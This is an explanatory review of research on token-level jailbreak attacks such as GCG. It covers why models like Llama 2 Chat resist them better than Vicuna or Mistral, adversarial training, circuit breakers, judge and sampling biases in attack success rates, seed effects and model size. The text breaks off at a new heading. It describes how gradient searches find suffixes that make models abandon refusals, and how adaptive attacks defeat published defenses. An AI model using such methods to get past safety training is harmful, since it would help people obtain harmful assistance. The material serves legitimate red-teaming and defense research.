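# Which training choices make language models resist token-level optimization attacks

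## Token-level attacks and the training meant to resist them

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. An attacker can get around this training with a token-level optimization attack, in which a program searches for a string of tokens (text fragments) that makes the model comply when added to the request. The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023. Models differ greatly in how well they resist it.

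In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran GCG against a range of open models with the same 400 harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that got a harmful answer, was 32.5% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and 69.8% for Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct, a model of about the same size. These rates understate the gap because a quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, and the attack succeeds on those only if the model actually reproduces the text, which small models rarely manage. On the 200 plain requests for harmful help, the rates were 34.5% and 88%.

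Both models have about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2 was not the more capable of the two. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported that Mistral's base model beat even the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark it ran. The difference must come from something else about how the two companies built their models.

### From base model to chat model

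A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its tokenizer cuts text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in both Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The model then swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B) that the later layers transform. Finally, it computes the probability of each vocabulary entry coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the first few words of a reply strongly affect the rest, and a reply that opens with agreement will probably go on to give the answer.

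Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse requests.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers show the model prompts paired with good replies and adjust its parameters to make the tokens of those replies more probable. Meta's team stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples because the model's own answers were often competitive with those written by annotators. The team concluded that the annotators' time would be more useful in the following stage.

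That stage, preference optimization, trains on comparisons. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two replies and marks the better one; Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these judgments. Developers can use them in two common ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before the stage began.

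A model can learn to refuse at any of these later stages, and Llama 2 Chat did so at all of them. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw out unsafe replies, along with the safe replies they wanted, and Meta mixed these into the SFT data. Training examples that show or reward refusing are called safety data. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched to RLHF for safety, with a separate safety reward model and harder prompts. Meta also used context distillation, in which the model answered under an added instruction to be safe and responsible and was then trained to give the same answers without that instruction.

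Touvron and colleagues suggested in passing that thorough RLHF might make a model more robust to jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get around its refusals. They had human-written jailbreaks in mind. Meta's annotators practised tricks a person can type, such as role play, false premises, metaphor and misspelling. Llama 2 Chat was released before GCG appeared, so it could not have trained on GCG strings, and its resistance to them is a side effect of something else.

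### What the search does

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed GCG to exploit the weakness of opening words. The program adds a string to a harmful request, measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a sentence agreeing to help, and repeatedly changes the string's tokens to raise that probability. It chooses the changes using gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would affect the result. Computing gradients requires the model's weights (its parameters), so the attack can run directly only on models whose weights the attacker has. Its success also depends on the attack budget, which is the number of search steps or amount of computation the attacker is willing to use.

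In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find token sequences that pushed a language model toward a chosen output. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, describe GCG as an adaptation of that procedure to models with safety training. When Mazeika and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time, while four other token-level methods had success rates from 1.4% to 15.3%. This partly explains why GCG, a 2023 attack, became the standard comparison in this line of research. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, still describe the family of attacks it started as a standard tool for automated red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults.

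The attack on open models alarmed people in 2023 mainly because it also worked on other models. Zou's group found that strings tuned on open models succeeded against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights they did not have. This is called a transfer attack. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the finding, but transfer was inconsistent when they tried a wider set of 13 open models. It was close to zero for the six models whose developers had used preference optimization for safety. A model that resists strings tuned on other models can still fail against one tuned on itself, so transfer tests don't measure resistance to a direct search.

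The strings look like gibberish because the search scores them by their effect on the reply, without rewarding grammar or sense. A person testing a model by hand is therefore unlikely to come across one. On their project page, Zou and colleagues noted that developers can often patch a hand-written jailbreak once they know about it, but an automated search can produce a virtually unlimited supply of new strings. They doubted that anyone could patch the weakness completely, because computer vision researchers had struggled with similar attacks for ten years.

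Jailbreaks in ordinary language rely instead on a role-play scenario, a persuasive pretext or an invented emergency, and a person or another language model can write them. A defense may stop one kind of attack and leave the other almost untouched, so calling a model "robust" means little without naming the attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, which then succeeded on only 5.5% of requests, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr 7B, the nearest comparable model without that training. They also tried TAP, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises readable prompts. TAP succeeded almost as often with R2D2 (60.8%) as with Zephyr (66.5%). Llama 2 7B Chat does worse than R2D2 against GCG but far better against TAP, which succeeded on 9.3% of requests.

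### Two defenses that go beyond ordinary safety training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it trains. Developers run an attack to find inputs that break the current version, update the parameters so that the model refuses those inputs, and then attack the updated model. They repeat the attack because every update changes which strings work, so a fixed list of old attack strings soon becomes outdated. R2D2 is one example. Searching over tokens is slow, especially when it has to be repeated throughout training. A variant called continuous adversarial training takes less compute because it alters the embeddings directly instead of searching for tokens that would produce them.

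In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a training method that targets a model's internal states rather than the wording of its refusals. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The method retrains the model so that the activations behind harmful answers move away from their old values, while those for harmless text stay about the same. A model trained this way may start a harmful answer and then lapse into nonsense. The hope is that the defense will work whichever attack string is used, because it acts on the harmful answer rather than on the particular attack.

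### The models that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few models that are no longer current, but their weights are public and their developers described the training in varying detail.

Llama 2 Chat comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. During most of the RLHF stage, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from the 70B model, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained all three models on the selected answers. The 7B model that resists GCG so well therefore learned partly by imitating a larger one, which complicates any neat contrast between imitation and preference training. Mazeika and colleagues call the Llama 2 Chat models "adversarially trained", but in a looser sense than the one above, since the attackers were people writing prompts by hand.

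Vicuna had no training like this. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes the original version, which was made by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. Training the 7B version cost around $140, and LMSYS warned that the model had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety". Vicuna does refuse many harmful requests, probably because the training conversations included ChatGPT's own refusals. The HarmBench tests used a later version, 1.5, which starts from the Llama 2 base model. Vicuna 7B therefore has the same size, tokenizer and pretraining as Llama 2 7B Chat, so any difference between them comes from later training. GCG succeeds on 65.5% of requests with Vicuna 7B, about twice the rate for the Meta model.

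Mistral 7B Instruct is a lightly tuned model. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the first version on public instruction data and called it a simple and preliminary demonstration. For safety, they offered an optional system prompt, an instruction that an operator places before the conversation. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test, but the prompt is not part of the model's training and an operator can leave it out. The HarmBench figures are for version 0.2, for which Mazeika and colleagues also list no specific safety measures.

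Zephyr 7B is a second model built on the Mistral base, by a team at the AI company Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first applied SFT with roughly 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. They then applied DPO with replies to 64,000 prompts, which GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They wanted a helpful model and stated that they had not considered safety. In the HarmBench tests, Zephyr complied with 83% of harmful requests without any attack, so GCG had little room to raise the rate, which reached 90.5%. Because Zephyr went through preference optimization without an effort to teach refusals, this result suggests that preference optimization by itself does not make models resistant.

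Three models from 2024 appear in more recent experiments. Meta trained Llama 3 with SFT and DPO, including safety examples in both. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored harmlessness among other qualities. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 from a Llama 3.1 base model. The institute included refusal examples in the SFT data, then applied DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It also published the training data and code, so outsiders can remove one ingredient and retrain the model with the rest unchanged (an ablation), which nobody outside Meta can do with Llama 2 Chat.

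### The candidate explanations

Researchers and developers have offered, or at least entertained, seven explanations for why some models hold out longer than others:

- Model size: a larger model might go on recognizing a harmful request however much gibberish surrounds it.
- The tokenizer: its vocabulary fixes which strings a search can try, and perhaps how easily the search finds a good one.
- The amount and coverage of safety data: more refusals, over more topics and phrasings, might leave fewer gaps.
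- The method of refusal training: a model that only imitates refusals might learn their surface, while comparisons or rewards might teach something harder to dislodge.
- The depth of refusal: if refusing depends almost wholly on the first few tokens of the reply, an attack that changes those tokens has done most of its work.
- Adversarial training: the model may have met similar attacks already.
- Defenses that act on internal representations, such as circuit breakers.

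Several of these training choices usually change together. Meta used curated safety data, a preference-training stage and repeated red-teaming for Llama 2 Chat, and Vicuna had none of them. Llama 2 Chat resists token-level attacks better than Vicuna, but comparing the two can't show which of the three choices made the difference.

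## What measurements and comparisons between models can prove

With the same requests, GCG succeeded about twice as often against Vicuna 7B as against Llama 2 7B Chat. There may be fewer strings that make Llama 2 Chat comply, or such strings may be just as common but harder to find. The test may also have been poorly suited to Llama 2 Chat, and a better search would have succeeded as often against it as GCG did against Vicuna.

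Nobody can try every possible attack string. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible 20-token strings for Llama 3 8B at more than 10^100. The defense it proposes works largely by misleading the search, so a low attack success rate against it wouldn't imply that working strings are rare. Any successful attack proves that a working string exists, but when an attack fails, there may still be one that its search didn't find within its budget.

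### One forbidden word

Safety training could fail because developers cannot define harm precisely, or because training cannot enforce even a precise definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) isolates the second possibility by defining a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions designed to elicit the word, on topics from sport to fairy tales. They then used DPO to train three 7B models (an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat) to prefer answers without it.

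Before this training, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their replies to held-out test questions. Afterwards they never used it, but GCG strings made them use it again in at least 96% of replies.

Next the team tried adversarial training, continuing DPO with GCG strings attached to half of the training questions. When tested on strings that had not appeared in training, no model used the word. The team could have reported a complete defense from this test alone. But when they ran the search again, this time against the retrained models, the word appeared in more than 91% of each model's replies.

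Training did increase the effort an attack required. For the LLaMA-based model, the search needed 100 steps before any training, more than 500 after DPO and 2,300 after adversarial training. The strings also had to be much longer, so each step took more computation and the step counts understate the increase. The trained models were therefore harder to break, but Kim and colleagues found no sign that training had eliminated the working strings, even for a rule simple enough for a child to apply.

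The same model can look resistant or vulnerable depending on the test setup. The fresh search at first made surprisingly little headway against the retrained Llama 2 Chat, then succeeded almost completely after a change to the setup.

### Tests that are too weak

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original researchers had usually either reused a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a general-purpose search such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defense.

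Some of these defenses address a different problem (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and the requests differed between defenses. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to rank defenses. The results do support treating a near-zero ASR as evidence only about the attack until someone has seriously tried to beat the defense. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-guided searches currently unreliable and generally recommend other methods. When GCG does worse on one model than on another, part of the gap may come from how well GCG suits each model.

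Kim and colleagues make the same point by treating the share of attempts a defense stops under any one attack as an upper bound on its true strength. Testing more attacks can lower that bound but not raise it.

### Success rates and changes in success rates

ASR depends on a judge, usually another language model or a simple program, that decides which replies count as harmful. Since some models comply with harmful requests that nobody has disguised, a second score subtracts the rate for plain requests:

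Change in ASR = ASR with the attack − ASR without it

Mazeika and colleagues list both rates for each model, so readers can calculate the change. The table uses their 200 plain requests for harmful help. Orca 2 is a Microsoft model fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base without explicit attention to safety. The last column divides the change by the share of requests the model initially refused.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG | Change in ASR | Refusals overturned |
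|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 34.5% | 34.5 points | 35% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 56.0% | 15.0 points | 25% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 46.0% | 88.0% | 42.0 points | 78% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 68.5 points | 87% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 7.5 points | 44% |

By change in ASR, Zephyr appears the most resistant of the five models, but only because it refused few requests even without the attack. The last column corrects for this but assumes, not always correctly, that a model will still answer the requests it already answered once the string is added. Orca 2 13B complied with 44% of plain requests, but with only 28.8% when Mazeika and colleagues added a single GCG string meant to work for many requests. The string apparently spoiled some answers that the model would otherwise have given, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

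Orca 2 7B has a much higher attack success rate (ASR) than Llama 2 Chat, yet its refusals may hold up about as well under attack. One plausible reason is that Orca 2 refuses only the most blatant requests, where refusals are easiest to maintain, while Llama 2 Chat refuses everything on the list, including borderline requests. Plain ASR is the number that matters when deciding whether to release a model. But it combines how often a model refuses with how firmly it refuses, which is a problem when studying what makes refusals hard to break.

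### Counting the attacker's effort

All of these rates ignore cost. A model that gives way at once and a model that gives way on the tenth attempt both score 100% if the test allows ten attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose to measure the attacker's computation instead of counting attempts. Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary calculation. Running a text through a model takes roughly

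2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, and computing gradients takes about twice that again. They add up the cost of every step, including the cost of judging the replies.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests that an attack has broken against the average computation spent per request, with one point for each number of steps allowed. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which the attack has broken half of the requests. It counts as infinite if the attack never breaks half within its budget. Average efficiency measures how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation, which helps to distinguish between models that never reach 50% risk.

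Two attacks with the same attack success rate (ASR) can need different amounts of compute. On the Tulu 3 base model, before any safety training, GCG and an attack that wraps requests in ready-made jailbreak templates both reached an ASR of 100%, but GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50% risk and the templates needed 9.2 trillion. Which of two models resists better can also depend on how much compute the attacker uses. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with prompts that another model kept rewriting, the version with extra safety training was easier to break on a small compute budget and harder to break on a large one.

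These measures were applied to models of several sizes and at successive training stages, but two features of the method limit what the comparisons can show. The attacks ran for at most ten steps, so an infinite value means only that the attack did not succeed within ten steps. Researchers commonly run GCG for 500 steps, and the retrained purple model resisted for 2,300. The compute per step also rises with the number of parameters by definition, so each step against a 7B model takes 14 times as much compute as a step against a 0.5B model, even if both models break after the same number of steps. The extra compute matters to an attacker who has to pay for it, but it isn't evidence that the larger model has learned to refuse better.

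Researchers disagree about what makes a defense secure. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computation to test whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They think a defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day should not count as secure in the way that good encryption is. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have budgets, so making an attack expensive could work as well as making it fail. Developers choosing a defense may have to take a side, but researchers can study why models differ without settling the question, because a twentyfold difference in search effort needs explaining even if it doesn't make a model secure.

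### Settings that move the score

Two laboratories can use the same measure on the same model and still get different numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length at which replies were cut off could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They saw this with a judge from earlier work that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Its result can depend on where the reply stops, presumably because a model can begin agreeably and decline a few sentences later. Papers had used different cut-offs, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that comparisons between them were effectively meaningless. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

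They also checked judges against human labels. Phrase matching agreed with people on 70% of replies, a GPT-4 judge on 88% and their own classifier on 93%. When the model first refused and then complied, phrase matching was right only 45% of the time.

Overall accuracy is not enough, though. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a short calculation. If an attack truly succeeds at a rate α, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

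(share of harmful replies it catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

A judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose that an attack succeeds half the time on each model, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it catches 90% of the harmful replies from the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. If it catches 76% of the harmful replies from the second model and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%, which is 14 points lower.

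Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely made this error with other models. They also suspect that gibberish strings cause models to give rambling, off-topic replies that judges count as successes. If so, published attack success rates for GCG are somewhat too high, especially for the models that ramble most.

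The number of tries can matter more than length or judge. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG. GCG got one reply per request, while Huang and colleagues' method drew 392 and kept the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98). To test repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent another team's 160 requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got at least one "harmful" reply for 83% of them.

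That figure should be discounted because some of the 160 requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and because the other team had already measured 31% on this model with single replies. Still, it is far above the 0% that Llama 2 7B Chat scored on plain requests in HarmBench, where the model gives one reply and always picks the most probable next token. HarmBench rates measure how often that one reply is harmful, not the chance that a persistent user gets something harmful out of the model.

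The system prompt is also part of what is being tested, so a tester who includes Mistral's optional safety prompt and one who leaves it out are testing different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues list the system prompt among the settings that define a target, but they do not measure how much it changes the score. A prompt that stops plain requests might be much less effective against a search that can adapt to it.

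### Within families and between them

All this argues for taking comparisons from a single laboratory that holds its settings fixed. The HarmBench comparison is the broadest of that kind, with 33 models and 18 attacks, although the laboratory did not run every attack on every model. Mazeika and colleagues found ASR to be stable within model families and highly variable between them, and they concluded that training data and algorithms are "far more important than model size". The GCG results for families with more than one size, again on the 200 plain requests for harmful help, look like this:

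| Family | Smallest model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 34.5% (7B) | 28.0% (13B), 36.0% (70B) |
| Orca 2 | 56.0% (7B) | 58.0% (13B) |
| Qwen | 79.5% (7B) | 83.5% (14B) |
| Baichuan 2 | 80.5% (7B) | 87.0% (13B) |
| Koala | 82.5% (7B) | 83.0% (13B) |
| Vicuna | 90.0% (7B) | 87.0% (13B) |

Written out, the argument from these numbers runs:

1. Models in one family differ in size and in little else.
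2. ASR barely changes within a family.
3. ASR differs greatly between families.
4. What separates one family from another is how their developers trained them.
5. So training matters more than size.

Models in the same family differ mainly in size, but each one is pretrained separately, so comparing them mixes the effect of size with chance differences between runs.

How much ASR changes with model size within a family depends on the attack. With ordinary GCG it barely changes, and even the eight-point gap between Llama 2 13B and 70B could be chance, since the test used only 200 requests. AutoPrompt, an older token-level attack, succeeded on 75.5% of requests on Vicuna 7B and 47.0% on Vicuna 13B. Another older method did better on the larger model, with 30.5% on Baichuan 2 7B and 66.0% on the 13B model. The version of GCG that looks for one string to cover many requests succeeded on 20.0%,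 8.7% and 5.5% of requests on the Llama 2 Chat models, from smallest to largest. Only Llama 2 Chat has a GCG result above 14B, so the comparisons within the other five families cover only about a twofold difference in size.

Llama 2 Chat and Orca 2 account for nearly all of the large variation between families. Every other rate in the table is between 79.5% and 90.0%. Baichuan 2 is in that range even though its developers filtered the pretraining data for safety, red-teamed the model and used reinforcement learning with a harmlessness reward. The amount of safety training alone therefore doesn't predict how the families rank.

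Attributing the differences between model families to training is the weakest step. Families differ in pretraining data, tokenizer, safety data, method of refusal training and often the default system prompt, so a low attack success rate for one family could come from any of these or from several together.

The table contains a better comparison, among three models built on the same Llama 2 base model. Their rates are 34.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat, 56.0% for Orca 2 7B and 90.0% for Vicuna 7B. Only later training can explain these differences, because the models share a tokenizer and pretraining. Tokenizers and pretraining could still matter in other comparisons.

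Finally, whether fine-tuning appears more important than size depends on how much each varies in the sample. The fine-tuning in the table ranges from no deliberate safety work to months of it at Meta, while most of the sizes differ by a factor of two. A narrower conclusion holds despite all of these objections. With the base model fixed, later training can change GCG's success rate by more than 50 percentage points, and within Llama 2 Chat, a tenfold increase in size barely changed it.

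### The same training, repeated

Chance is the one difference between models that HarmBench could not examine. Pretraining starts from random parameter values and takes its data in a random order, both fixed by a number called the random seed. If a developer repeated the whole process with a new seed, the second model might not break as often as the first, or on the same prompts. Outsiders can't check this for Llama 2 because Meta released only one run of each size.

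In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They started from public 1B base models pretrained on 25 data recipes, which differed in text sources and filtering, with three seeds per recipe. They then gave each base model the same post-training from the Tulu 3 project, SFT with safety data followed by DPO, in two separate runs with the examples in a different order each time. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the team recorded how often it failed to refuse.

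Pairs of models were compared by correlating their patterns of failures, with 1 meaning a perfect match, and correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies. Two models built on the same pretraining run matched almost perfectly, at 0.984. Two models with the same data recipe but different pretraining seeds matched at 0.811, and models with different recipes were only slightly lower, at 0.779. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. So which jailbreaks worked on a model depended mostly on the particular pretraining run and very little on the data behind it.

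Pretraining a model again from the same seed did not reproduce it. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one of the models on their own hardware, and the new models matched the original and each other at only about 0.844. GPUs can round and order their calculations slightly differently each time, and over a long training run these differences seem to be enough to produce a different model. Chang and colleagues detected no effect from sharing only the starting values or only the order of the data.

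How often a model breaks is a separate question, and there the data counted for more. Chang and colleagues split the variation between models in their average failure rate into three parts:

- 49% went with the data recipe (95% interval: 12% to 70%)
- 32% went with the pretraining run within a recipe (16% to 59%)
- 19% went with the order of examples in post-training (11% to 37%)

The intervals are so wide that it is uncertain whether data or luck matters more, but it is much clearer that luck isn't negligible. Comparing two data recipes by training one model on each ranks them in the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. As an estimate of its recipe's average, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical differences between recipes. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced the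 standard error to 1.99 points.

The judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while an audit suggested 27.8%. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and still found that models from the same run matched more closely. The judge's errors therefore don't seem to have caused this pattern, but the absolute rates are not very reliable. The pattern also held at 150 and 300 million parameters, and for one recipe when the team replaced the safety data with data from other public sources.

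The 19% covers only the order in which models saw their post-training examples. All 150 models in the main comparison had the same safety data and training methods, so the split cannot show how much changing those would matter. The spread between Llama 2 Chat, Orca 2 and Vicuna suggests that it would matter a lot. Those three models share one pretraining run, so their differences do not come from the larger source of random variation that Chang and colleagues found.

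The jailbreaks in this experiment were fixed texts in ordinary language, most of them written before the models existed, whereas GCG builds a new string for each model it attacks. Some of the findings should still apply to GCG. A single model is one draw from the runs its recipe could have produced, so a gap of a few points between two models, such as most of the gaps within families in HarmBench, is weak evidence about how they were trained. The low match between runs also suggests that strings tuned on one model will often fail on another, even a close relative. The size of the differences between runs may not carry over. GCG can be used to search for whatever weakness a particular run has, and if every run has some, ASR under GCG could vary less between runs than these failure rates do. It could also vary more, if some runs are much harder to search.

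A direct test would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack string for a 7B model on one A100, a data-center GPU. At that speed, attacking 150 models with 200 requests each would take about 10,000 GPU-hours. Models with 1B parameters would take considerably less.

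## Model size

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues had people try to draw harmful answers from models of three sizes and found a weak tendency for larger models to hold up better. Mazeika and colleagues set out with that finding in mind and saw no such tendency within model families. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "larger models are more robust" can mean three different things:

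- Size protects by itself: a larger model resists longer even if nobody has trained it to resist.
- Size helps safety training: the same training makes a larger model harder to break than a smaller one.
- Size only raises the attacker's costs: the search needs as many steps as before, but each step takes more computation.

An attack's total computation depends on both the number of steps and the computation each step takes. To find out whether size makes a model more resistant, researchers therefore have to compare the number of steps, or the success rate after a fixed number of steps.

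### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of ten public models that share a design and were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B.

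Attacks on classifiers don't test refusal, but they are a reasonable substitute. A model with a few million parameters can't hold a conversation, so it has no refusals to break, but it can learn to recognize spam. A label is also clearly right or wrong, which avoids the problems with judges. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model classified a text correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

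The researchers used six tasks. Two were ordinary tasks, spotting spam and telling positive from negative IMDB film reviews. In two others, models chose which of a pair of conversations showed the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. The last two were artificial, checking whether two passwords matched and picking the longer of two words. The researchers trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, none of them attacked.

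On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the trend reversed over part of the range, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models resisted attacks somewhat better on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on Spam and not clearly on the helpfulness task.

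Some of this unevenness may come from the tasks. No model reached 75% accuracy on the two conversation tasks, so many of the correct answers were probably marginal enough for a small disturbance to flip. But every model had at least 98% accuracy on Spam before the attack, and the reversal still occurred there.

Howe and colleagues also counted search steps and report that attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more of them to reach a given success rate, though this fits poorly with their own Spam result. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers of steps across sizes. In both families, attacking larger models always took more total computation. For the Qwen2.5 classifiers, this increase came mostly from more computation per step.

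To compare sizes fairly, the team divided the computation spent on an attack by the computation spent on pretraining the model, which is about

6 × number of parameters × number of pretraining tokens

The number of parameters appears in both the attack's computation and the pretraining computation, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. Since all Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, the same fraction of pretraining computation allows the same number of search steps at every size. The correction works less well for Qwen2.5. The team estimates that the 0.5B model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so a given fraction allows about 1.7 times as many steps against the 0.5B model, which makes it look weaker than it is.

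On this scale, the success rate p rose smoothly with the attacker's computation C, roughly as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log C + b

When p is small, this means p grows in proportion to C^a. Doubling the computation doubles the success rate if a = 1 and multiplies it by about 1.4 if a = 0.5. A smaller a is better for the defender, because extra computation then raises the success rate less. Larger models usually had a smaller a, but there were exceptions. Under GCG, model size had little effect on a in the password and word-length tasks.

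So size can protect a model by itself, but whether it does depends on the task, and a developer couldn't count on it.

### Size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds of 1,000 examples that mixed clean texts with texts containing new GCG strings. This lowered the attack success rate at every model size. On several tasks the rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

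Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more total computation, because each example takes more to process and each attack string takes more to find. A developer with few good attack examples would do better with a large model, while one with limited computing power would do better with a small one.

Larger models need fewer examples, but this is not strong evidence that size helps safety training. Where larger models started out harder to fool, they kept their lead through adversarial training but did not extend it. A model that starts closer to the target level of robustness will reach it in fewer rounds, even if it learns no more from each round than a small model does.

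The better evidence for this idea comes from attacks that differed from the ones in training. The team trained models on attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings placed about 90% of the way through. Larger Pythia models trained on Spam kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With strings at the very beginning, no model size was reliably protected. Against BEAST, a weaker token-level attack, protection carried over about equally well at all sizes. When the team trained on random tokens and then tested with GCG, small models benefited more than large ones, with attack success rates falling from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models had learned a simple rule about odd endings, which was of little use to large models. Larger models thus seem better at resisting attacks similar to those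 in training, but not at every kind of transfer.

### Who gains when both sides spend more

Suppose the attacker and the developer both double their computation. To see who gains, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed to reach a 2% attack success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The points for a given model size lie near a straight line, which means that

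attack computation needed ∝ (training computation)^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, doubling the training forces the attacker to double the search, and the two sides stay level. If s is below 1, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling. With an s of 0.5, for instance, the developer would have to spend four times as much on training to make the attacker spend twice as much.

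The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so the attacker's position improves when both sides increase compute at the same rate. This does not mean that attacking takes less compute than defending, because the slope measures how fast the attacker's compute requirement rises, not how high it already is. A developer also trains the model once, while an attacker needs more compute for each new request.

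The lines for larger models were also more favorable to the defender. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than training it against attacks. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute needed for each training round and each search step, so this alone doesn't change the ratio between attack and defense compute. The ratio improves for the defender only if the larger model needs fewer training rounds or takes more search steps to attack, and the larger Pythia models did need fewer rounds.

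Still, this is a long extrapolation. To keep the amount of computation comparable, the team gave the smallest Pythia model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, so the line for the largest model covers just the start of adversarial training. The results are also limited to classifiers and one way of training them. Methods that need less computation would shift the balance. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) cut the computation per training step for similar classifiers by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Such a saving would presumably help at every size, so it is little evidence about whether larger models are better placed.

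### Chat models that refuse

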